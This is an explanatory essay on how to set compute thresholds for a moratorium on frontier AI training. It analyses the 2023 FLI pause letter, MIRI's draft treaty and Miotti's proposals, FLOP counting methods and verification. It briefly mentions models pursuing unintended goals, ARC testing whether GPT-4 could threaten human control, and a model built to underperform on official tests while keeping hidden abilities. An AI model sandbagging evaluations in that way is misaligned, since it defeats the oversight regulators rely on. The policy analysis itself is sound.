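# Defining the Threshold for a Moratorium on Training More Capable AI Models

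## What a moratorium threshold has to specify

A moratorium on AI training is a temporary ban on a defined kind of training, which companies can adopt by agreement and governments can impose by law or treaty. It aims to keep developers from building models more capable than existing ones, usually until there is good evidence that they can do so safely. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More detailed proposals have followed, including draft treaties.

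A moratorium needs a threshold above which nobody may train a model. Developers have to be able to apply it before starting a run that may cost many millions of dollars, and rival governments have to be able to tell whether they complied. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "pause button" for computing power and points out that verification has no benchmark if the rule is unclear.

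### How developers build a large model

A large AI model consists of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training adjusts the parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict an enormous body of data, much of it text. A program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. All later training is called post-training. The developer may fine-tune the model on a smaller set of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Using the trained model doesn't change its parameters but still takes computing power, and a lot of it when the model reasons at length before answering.

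Researchers call this computing work "compute" and measure it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of steps over a whole training run, and people often confuse it with a machine's speed in steps per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A thousand of these processors would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), and longer in practice, since processors rarely run at full speed.

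Capability means what a model can do, such as write a working program or find a security flaw in someone else's code. Researchers estimate it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score different models. The scores are only evidence of capability, because a small change in the wording of a question can shift a model's answers considerably, and a failed test does not prove that the model lacks the skill.

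Scaling laws connect compute to capability. In past data, a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises, and lower error tends to go with higher capability. A more capable model can do more harm if somebody misuses it or if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Heim and Koessler stress that every link in this chain is an imperfect correlation. They conclude that compute is a measurable proxy for risk, but "a very crude" one.

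### Six blanks in a prohibition

A law against training AI models beyond a set limit has to specify six things: the quantity to measure, the number, the activity the ban covers, who measures and when, how the number changes, and what follows a breach. Proposals vary widely in how many of these they specify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only some of which specify a compute threshold. Among the most complete is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, and describe it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

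Their draft sets the threshold in training compute. They would have preferred to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Because computers can store numbers in longer or shorter formats, the draft counts operations either as they occurred or as their equivalent in a common 16-bit format, whichever total is higher. A developer then gains nothing by choosing a format that gives a lower count.

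The draft treaty bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues expect models below the limit to be harmless with the algorithms of that time, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improve. A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the treaty.

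The activity is a "training run", which the draft defines as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, whether in pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Prompting a finished model does not count, because it changes no parameters. If the draft gave a number without a definition, a developer could argue that two runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP each both comply, even when the second continues the first.

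Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer's government must report the run to the treaty's technical body and provide the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be physically present at the site and approve the run in writing. Because the estimate may be wrong and the model may develop unexpected capabilities, the technical body may also monitor the run, ask for copies of the partly trained model, and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities.

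Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially has two members, the United States and China, and each holds a veto. The draft gives less guidance on when the limit should rise again, and negotiators will find few precedents. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether; they mostly regulate how a single state may leave.

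The draft requires a government that discovers a training run above the limits to report and halt it. The run may resume only if the technical body approves. If a state keeps breaching the limits, Scher and colleagues foresee that other parties might have to disable its chips.

### Five tests of a workable threshold

A clause can fill in all six blanks and still fail. Heim and Koessler list the features that make a quantity useful to regulators, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulties of deciding which models a regulation should cover. Together, the two lists suggest five tests for a clause.

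Developers have to be able to tell in advance whether the ban covers a planned run. A compute threshold suits this well, because developers of large models have to budget for their runs and can estimate the total compute from the model's design and the amount of data. Abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, which makes capability a poor basis for the threshold. Schuett and colleagues see little sense in making duties that apply before training depend on abilities that nobody can observe until later.

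An outsider has to be able to check whether a developer has crossed the threshold. The owner of a data centre can see how much computing a customer has done without reading the customer's code or data. Checking a claim about capability requires access to the model and the skill to test it.

A moratorium threshold has to separate dangerous training runs from harmless ones. A false positive is a harmless run that the ban forbids, and a false negative is a dangerous run that it permits. Lawyers call rules with these faults over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Lowering the limit forbids more dangerous runs but also more harmless ones, and raising it permits more of both. Only a better proxy for danger reduces both errors together, which is why so much of the argument over thresholds is about what to measure rather than where to set the limit.

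The threshold has to be hard to game. With a given architecture and training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a limit also gets a weaker model. Benchmark scores are easier to game, because a developer can build a model that does poorly on the official test but keeps the abilities the test was supposed to detect.

Finally, the threshold has to stay valid over time. Compute is the weakest measure here, because better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Finke says that a compute limit will not pause AI development at all, even if it is set below what developers commonly use, because methods and data will keep improving. Scher and colleagues accept much of this, and their draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

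No quantity proposed so far comfortably passes all five. Heim and Koessler describe a frequent trade-off between how easily a quantity can be measured and how closely it tracks risk. Finke finds the same difficulty in the conditions for raising a limit, since unambiguous conditions, such as a fixed date, are poor evidence of whether the risk has fallen. How to settle the trade-off depends on how much the parties fear AI. Finke assumes governments fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and therefore ranks accuracy above ease of verification. Governments that fear AI less might well put ease of verification first.

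### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long distinguished rules from standards. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it applies the standard to what somebody did. A driver who does 75 on a dry, empty motorway breaks the rule but endangers nobody, while one who does 65 in thick fog obeys it and may kill someone. A sensible judge applying the standard would get both cases right, but neither driver could have been certain of the verdict while driving.

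A ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP is a rule in this sense, and a ban on "dangerous" training would be a standard. The draft by Scher and colleagues has both. Its first article commits states not to engage in activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, which is a standard, and its fourth article sets compute limits, which are rules. Under the treaty, AI development that exceeds the limits without authorisation is assumed to aim at superintelligence, so an inspector who finds an unauthorised run of 10^25 FLOP does not have to prove what the developer intended.

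There seems to be a strong reason to base a moratorium on a rule, even a clumsy one, and to keep a standard for cases the rule did not foresee. Developers need to know before a training run begins whether it is allowed. If a court or an inspectorate decides afterwards, the model already exists, and somebody may have copied or stolen it. There is still a serious case for standards in AI regulation generally. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators begin mostly with broad principles and move towards specific rules over time, because the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are immature, and precise rules go out of date or encourage box-ticking. Their advice, though, is for developers who continue to develop models under close supervision. The warning about box-ticking also applies to a moratorium, since a developer can plan a run that stops just short of the threshold.

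### Why a ban needs a better line than a reporting duty

Some thresholds impose duties without forbidding anything. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks. Heim and Koessler think compute works as an initial filter for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny. In general, they think a crude proxy should trigger light, provisional duties, and that burdensome or final ones call for a more precise measure.

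The principle rests on what happens after a mistake. If a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, the developer fills in forms and runs some tests, and the regulator can lift the remaining duties once the tests find no problems. The AI Act allows developers to argue for this. A prohibition has no built-in review of this kind. If it stops a harmless run, there is no model to test, so nobody learns that the run would have been harmless. False negatives are also worse under a ban with no other safeguard, because runs below the threshold go ahead unexamined.

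Heim and Koessler add that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, so that they fall on fewer developers. Scher and colleagues do the reverse, setting the threshold for an outright ban at a tenth of the compute at which the European duties begin. By their own count, between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. The two proposals differ because they weigh errors differently. Heim and Koessler weigh burdens on companies and regulators against large-scale harm to society. Scher and colleagues think a single false negative could mean human extinction, so they would accept almost any number of needlessly forbidden runs to avoid one.

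Their draft requires a licence for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and bans it above 10^24. The technical body can grant exemptions above that level for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, but either member of the Executive Council can veto an exemption.

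## The 2023 call to pause training beyond GPT-4

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that made the idea of a moratorium famous, did not specify most of the six details a prohibition needs. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from new technology, dated the letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and more than 30,000 people have since signed it.

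### What the letter asked for

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" calls on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It says the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the labs cannot arrange this quickly, it says, governments should impose a moratorium.

The pause covered only training, so companies could keep selling existing models and doing research on them. The Future of Life Institute called for it to last at least six months and set no maximum. The labs and outside experts were to use the time to write safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but the institute did not require them to finish before the pause ended.

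A "verifiable" pause ought to be one that somebody outside a lab can check. The institute named no inspector and did not specify what evidence a lab would have to produce. It wanted new authorities to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, but it proposed building them alongside the pause, so nobody could have done the checking for at least the first few months. It also did not list the "key actors".

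The letter's threshold is the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", but its other passages suggest different measures of power. One quotes, with approval, OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute. Another describes a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", which refers to size and unexpected skills. The opening warns of the risks of "human-competitive intelligence", which refers to what a model can do.

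Nine days after the date on the letter, the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which includes the objection that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. The institute replied that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could, "for example", apply to runs above "some threshold", but it gave no number.

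In the same FAQ, the institute also described its demand as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". Size normally means the number of parameters, which is different from compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute and capability of AI models, lists two language models from the British lab DeepMind, Gopher with 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla with 70 billion. Training them took nearly the same compute, 6.3 × 10^23 and 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP respectively. The FAQ carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so its tentative answer, compute, was the institute's own interpretation of a phrase in a letter that thousands of other people had already signed.

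### Three readings of "more powerful"

If "more powerful" means trained with more compute, a lab would compare its planned total with GPT-4's, and it could train a stronger model as long as it used no more compute than GPT-4 did. Taken literally, this reading would also forbid fine-tuning GPT-4 for another day, since the total would then exceed GPT-4's own, though nobody seems to have meant that.

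Higher test scores are closer to what most people would understand by a more powerful model, but somebody has to choose the tests. A new model may score higher than GPT-4 on mathematics and lower on legal questions, and whether it is more powerful overall then depends on how much each subject counts.

The third possibility is that "more powerful" means more dangerous, which fits the letter's purpose best but is the hardest to apply. The blogger thezvi, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, complained that the institute had conflated two different worries: that AI will spread propaganda and take jobs, and that it will take control of the future or kill everyone. The complaint was about strategy, but the distinction also complicates the definition, because a model that writes more persuasive propaganda than GPT-4 but is no better at acting on its own would be more dangerous in the first sense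 and not the second.

A model's danger also depends on what people add to it after training. Less than two weeks after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave it plug-ins, which let it use outside software. thezvi thought that if GPT-4 was dangerous at all, it would be in combination with such additions. The pause would not have covered them, because they don't involve training a more powerful system.

### Why outsiders could not apply the line

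Defining the threshold by training compute requires knowing how much compute was used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI's technical report on the model did not disclose. As Fortune (2023) quoted it, the report contains no further details about the model's size, "hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, or similar". The Future of Life Institute set the threshold at GPT-4 even though it knew this, and it remarked in its newsletter that OpenAI had departed from the norm by giving no such details.

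OpenAI could therefore tell whether its own planned runs would exceed GPT-4's compute, but other developers had to guess. For most of them a guess was good enough, since a university group planning a run of 10^22 FLOP, for example, could be sure it was far below GPT-4's compute. Guessing was hardest for the few companies near the frontier, the only ones the institute meant to stop. In the FAQ, it described its target as "a very small pool of actors".

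Epoch AI has since estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In its survey of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI says it based this estimate on the hardware and the length of the training run, and it marks the figure as low-precision. In the spring of 2023, rival labs and governments had no official figure to work with.

Test scores were easier to get, because OpenAI had published some and outsiders could test GPT-4 with their own questions. But outsiders had no access to models still in training at Google or Anthropic, and there was no agreed set of tests for comparing them with GPT-4. Without both access and agreed tests, only the lab itself can check whether it has kept a promise not to exceed GPT-4's scores, and only after much of the training is over.

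Even OpenAI had little evidence of how dangerous GPT-4 was. Before the release, a research group called ARC tested whether the model might pose a threat to human control. According to thezvi, the finished model was substantially more capable than the version ARC tested, and ARC made less effort to turn GPT-4 into an independent agent than members of the public would make within a week of its release. OpenAI's account of the risks covered eleven kinds of harm. Comparing GPT-4's danger with a later model's would require placing each model on a scale, and it would be hard to reduce all eleven to a single position.

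### Later models against GPT-4

Two of the three readings can be applied in hindsight. The table uses Epoch's compute estimates and its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Epoch built the index later, so no developer could have consulted it in 2023.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | More compute than GPT-4? | Higher score than GPT-4? |
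|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4, updated version | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 121.7 | No | No |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July 2023 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 119.4 | No | No |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 111.4 | No | No |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | February 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 126.9 | Probably not | Yes, narrowly |
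| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 128.8 | Probably | Yes |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 131.0 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.0 | No | Yes |

Claude 3 Opus appears to be the first model on which the readings differ, since it beat GPT-4's score with about three quarters of the compute. The evidence for this is weak because Anthropic did not publish the compute. Epoch inferred it from the model's benchmark results, so the two columns are not independent. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put Claude 3 Opus anywhere between 7 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4 is well inside that range. Epoch estimated GPT-4o's compute with the same method.

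Phi-4 and DeepSeek-V3 are better examples, because Epoch is confident in its estimates of their compute. Phi-4 outscored GPT-4 with less than a twentieth of the operations, and DeepSeek-V3 did so with less than a sixth. A permanent ban on exceeding GPT-4's compute would have allowed both models, while a ban on exceeding its score would have prohibited them. Neither developer could have been certain in advance that its model would exceed that score.

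The scores also have a wide margin of error. Epoch gives GPT-4 a range of 121.4 to 133.4, and every higher-scoring model in the table falls within it. A regulator would have to decide how big a lead counts as "more powerful", and whether to decide unclear cases in the lab's favor or its own.

A threshold defined by a product's name also changes whenever the company changes the product. OpenAI updated GPT-4 in June 2023, and Epoch scores the June version four points below the March version, though both have the same training compute. Meta's Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, scores 122.5, which is above the June version of GPT-4 and below the March version.

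Compute and capability also give different results for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but in the opposite direction. Epoch estimates its training compute at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice GPT-4's, though this estimate again has low precision and is based partly on benchmark results. Measured by compute, Ultra was above the threshold. But the index provides no evidence that it was more powerful than GPT-4. Google announced Ultra in December 2023, and according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 held first place until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024.

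### What developers did in the six months

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the clearest public statement from a developer on 13 April 2023, speaking by video at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and Altman replied, "We are not and won't for some time" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

Altman's statement was public but fell some way short of the "public and verifiable" pause that the institute had asked for. He described OpenAI's schedule without promising to keep to it, he gave no date, and nobody outside the company could check. On the compute reading, OpenAI still appeared to comply, since it was training nothing above the line if GPT-5 was to be its next large run and had not begun.

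It is much weaker evidence of compliance on the other readings. AIwire (2023) printed a fuller version of his answer, in which he said that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised "all sorts of safety issues" and that the letter had left them out. He did not elaborate. BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) reports that at the same event he predicted the end of the era of "giant, giant models" and said that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. A company that improves its models without enlarging them can stay within a compute limit for years while their test scores rise.

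OpenAI continued to improve GPT-4. The June update scored lower on Epoch's index, as the table shows, so it did not violate the pause under either the compute reading or the score reading. In November 2023, after the six months were over, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo. The April 2024 version scores 127.6, and Epoch's estimate of its compute, 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, is practically the same as for the original GPT-4. Some of the work on GPT-4 Turbo may well have been done during the six months. If so, OpenAI was developing a model that would score higher than GPT-4 while truthfully denying that it was training GPT-5.

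Google's training of Gemini, announced in May 2023, is harder to square with the view that the labs more or less observed the pause by accident. Google could compare the run's compute with that of its own earlier runs, but it did not have GPT-4's total. If Epoch's estimates are right, training Gemini Ultra broke the pause if the limit is defined by compute. It may not have if the limit is defined by benchmark scores. Nobody can say whether it did if the limit is defined by danger, because nobody compared the two models on that measure.

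The new models that other developers released between March and September, including Claude 2 and Falcon-180B, stayed well below the line on compute and on score. This is poor evidence of restraint, since these developers had not yet caught up with GPT-4 and the pause would have required nothing of them. It would also have required nothing of some signatories. Fortune (2023) counted Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, among the first 1,100 or so. The pause would have allowed his company's July release of Stable Beluga 2, a language model that Epoch scores at 116.5.

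Altman agreed with parts of the letter's argument. According to Business Insider, he also said that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety after training it and before releasing it. But the institute wanted to stop the training, and a model whose release is delayed already exists inside the company.

### Critics of the wording and a defence

Altman's main complaint was that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". This was fair, since the letter gives no measure or number for the threshold and does not cover the work on existing models that he thought carried its own risks. But his position weakened the complaint, because OpenAI had declined to publish the most useful technical detail in the spring of 2023, the amount of compute used to train GPT-4.

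Some of the letter's supporters, including Thezvi, also wished it were more specific in places. He still considered the demand for concrete detail a bad objection. He argued that petitions and early proposals for cooperation never come with the details worked out, and that people who refuse to sign until they agree with every future clause will never manage to cooperate. He expected the pause itself to slow progress very little, because labs could keep collecting data and refining their methods, then train a better GPT-5 six months later. He thought the pause's value lay in showing that competing companies could agree to stop at all.

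The institute defended itself similarly in its FAQ, saying its "central hope" was that the companies racing each other would stop and coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It conceded that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months. On this view, the letter was an invitation to negotiate a definition, and it is unfair to read it as a draft statute. The institute's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had already halted some of the experiments because of possible hazards. At the conference, researchers and government experts decided which experiments to prohibit and designed rules for the rest.

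The precedent partly supports the defence, since the halt at Asilomar did come before the detailed rules. But a biologist knows whether an experiment uses recombinant DNA, whereas a Google engineer in April 2023 would have needed OpenAI's help to find out whether a planned model would be more powerful than GPT-4.

The defence is strongest for the voluntary half of the letter, since five or six companies that wanted to pause could have met, exchanged compute figures in confidence and agreed on a number within weeks. It does not cover the fallback, in which a government imposes a moratorium because the companies have failed to agree. That government cannot leave the definition to the same companies, and it can hardly punish anyone for exceeding a limit it hasn't named. The institute could have named a limit without knowing GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI kept secret. Any developer could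 have applied a flat limit of 10^25 FLOP, which, on Epoch's later estimates, would have stopped Gemini Ultra and allowed Claude 2 and Falcon-180B.

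## Setting a limit in training compute

Most of the moratoria that researchers and campaigners have drafted since the 2023 letter set a numerical threshold, nearly always in training compute. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed banning every AI system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

Compute is a single number that developers can estimate in advance, and it tracks the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and a run of 10^26 costs about $70 million, so a limit in that range does not affect universities and small firms.

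Large runs leave physical traces as well, because they need thousands of specialised chips, a large power supply and cooling. These traces are harder to detect for runs near the lower limits, though. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Ten thousand H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, and a thousand, which a satellite might well miss, could finish it in a month.

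Al Ramiah and colleagues also considered other hardware properties, such as memory speed and the speed of connections between chips. These affect how much of a machine's computing power a training run can use, but they vary too much between systems to make a clear trigger for a pause.

### Counting from the model

There are two ways to count the operations in a run. A developer who knows the model's design can use a short formula:

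Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for studying scaling laws, explains where the six comes from. Each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six.

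Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but more than six times the limit of 10^24 in Miotti's treaty. To keep the same model under the treaty's limit, the developer would have to stop training after about 2.4 trillion tokens.

The formula is most inaccurate for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with 37 billion parameters, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate, but 6 × 10^25 with 671 billion, which is six times the European threshold. The lower figure is correct, so a treaty that prescribes this formula must specify that "parameters" means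 those used for each token.

The formula also leaves out the operations a model uses to compare each token with others in the same passage, which the parameter count doesn't reflect. These operations grow with the length of the training passages. The fuller formula in *ScAn-Bench* includes them. By that formula, they add about 15% to the total for a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, when passages are 8,192 tokens long. With passages of 131,072 tokens, they would more than triple the total.

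Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. If the program repeats the whole prediction step, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Whether the extra third counts toward the limit depends on the rule's wording. Scher and colleagues base their count on "the number of mathematical operations done", which seems to include it.

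The developer also has to predict the number of tokens before the run, and may be tempted to exceed that number if the model is still improving.

### Counting from the hardware

An inspector who has not seen the design can count from the machines instead:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second, so they reach 10^24 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The 70-billion-parameter model above would take them six months to train.

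Utilisation is the hardest of the four figures for an outsider to know. If the inspector in this example knew that 1,000 chips had run for 29 days but assumed 30% utilisation, they would calculate 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, well under the limit.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, shows how much the utilisation figure can change an estimate of training compute. To find out which duties they had under the EU's AI Act, the developers multiplied the number of chips by training time, chip speed and utilisation for each stage of training. For the larger model they used utilisation figures measured on the smaller one, and the total came to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. This was about 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30% would have given, mainly because the chips ran at 85% utilisation in one long stage. The difference had no legal effect, because even at 100% utilisation the total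 would have been 7.1 × 10^23, far below the threshold of 10^25.

The figure for 100% utilisation is useful to an inspector because no run can exceed it. A thousand chips of this speed need at least about twelve days to reach 10^24 FLOP, whatever utilisation the developer reports.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s at 50% utilisation would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP using 8-bit numbers. At the 16-bit speed listed in their draft, the same chips would take about four years. The hardware count also includes any other work the chips did during that time, such as failed runs or answering customers' questions, unless someone subtracts it.

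Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method for counting training compute. They think the details are not critical, because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, and they suggest calculating it from the model's design. Their approach seems reasonable for a reporting duty, but under a ban, a developer who counts 9 × 10^23 operations and an inspector who counts 1.1 × 10^24 disagree about whether the run is legal. The treaty should therefore prescribe one method and specify who must apply it. Existing rules have not faced this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they rely on developers' self-reported figures and that no jurisdiction it covers has an independent technical means of checking them.

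### The numbers and what they trigger

Miotti also argued for a cap in a policy paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. He has since reissued it as *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), which recommends the same limit as the treaty draft, 10^24 FLOP. The table compares these two proposals with the draft by Scher and colleagues and with laws and bills that use compute thresholds.

| Text | Duties begin at (FLOP) | Ban on training begins at (FLOP) | Main consequences |
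|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty draft | 10^21 | 10^24 | Safeguards above the lower line; no development, possession or use above the upper one |
| Miotti's *Taking control* | No number | 10^24 | Only a single international project may go above the upper line |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10^22 | 10^24 | Approval and monitoring between the lines; no training above |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, cybersecurity |
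| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | None | Reports to the government on training, security and test results |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | None | Published safety information and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | None | Safety protocols and incident reports |
| US Senate bill S. 2938 | 10^26 | None | Federal evaluation before release |

All the bans are in proposals, and none of the laws forbids training a model of any size. The Senate bill goes furthest of the American texts. It would stop developers from releasing a model unless they take part in the federal programme, but they could still train it.

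The bans in the table are also set much lower than the reporting thresholds, but not every proposed ban is. Koopmanschap and Barten also list bans at 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, so supporters of a ban differ by a factor of a thousand on where to set the limit.

Much of the variation in proposed thresholds comes from where drafters want the line relative to the best existing models. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler distinguished three positions. A threshold above the frontier, then 10^26 or more, covers only models that nobody has built yet. The American executive order set one of this kind, and when Heim and Koessler wrote, no developer had officially reported a model that met its general threshold. A threshold at the frontier, between 10^25 and 10^26, also covers the best current models. The EU chose this, and its Act defines the capabilities it is concerned with as those that "match or exceed" those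 of the most advanced models. A threshold below the frontier, between 10^24 and 10^25, has the widest margin of safety and the most false positives. Heim and Koessler called it "a very cautious approach". Miotti, and Scher and colleagues, put their bans at the bottom edge of this range.

A fixed compute threshold falls relative to the frontier as training runs grow. At the growth rate that Heim and Koessler report, the largest runs use about sixteen times as much compute after two years. If that trend held, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP was no longer above the frontier by mid-2026 and now covers ordinary frontier models.

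The wording of a compute limit can matter as much as the number. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train large models in 16-bit or shorter formats. Read literally, the cap would hardly apply to these models, and the draft has no rule for converting between formats. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the higher of two counts. The EU's Act refers only to floating-point operations, while the American order covered "integer or floating-point operations". Heim and Koessler prefer the broader term, in case developers move to a different kind of arithmetic. The order also set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, on the view that even a smaller model of this kind could be a concern.

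In *Taking control*, Miotti gives several reasons for a limit of 10^24 FLOP. He cites a 1998 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s. He also cites GPT-4's high marks in professional exams, predictions by company leaders that human-level AI could arrive within a few years, and the steady improvement in training methods. He adds that the vast majority of AI development uses far less than 10^24 FLOP. These reasons support a low limit, but none of them supports 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. Moravec's forecast was also about processing speed, while the limit applies to total operations.

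Miotti describes the cap as "around the size of ChatGPT". He must mean the earlier model behind the product, because paying users already had GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about twenty times as much compute. He also warns twice that somebody could build human-level AI if the threshold is "too low", but he evidently means too high.

### How MIRI arrived at 10^24

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defended their number at more length in a separate post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The post is the fullest published argument for a particular limit.

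According to MIRI, the limit should let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. Setting it too low would waste a great deal of value, and setting it too high would be very dangerous. MIRI says nobody knows how high is too high, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or a model that could do AI research by itself.

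MIRI gives two reasons why scaling laws can't settle where to set the limit. First, they predict a model's prediction error, which doesn't by itself show what the model can do in the world. Somebody would have to connect the two, perhaps through a benchmark, and then show that the benchmark reflects real work. Second, the laws assume that training methods and data quality stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible once a halt had stopped progress in both, but the first limit would have to be set before then.

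MIRI next judges that the frontier may be close to the danger, though it admits it doesn't know for sure. It points to three signs. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. There was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up research inside the companies. OpenAI had also announced a plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

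MIRI argues that the world should be conservative if the danger may be near and nobody can tell how near. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It therefore sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, below the training compute of models that people already use. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI thinks that even the best models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, so experience gives some reason to think that 10^24 is safe.

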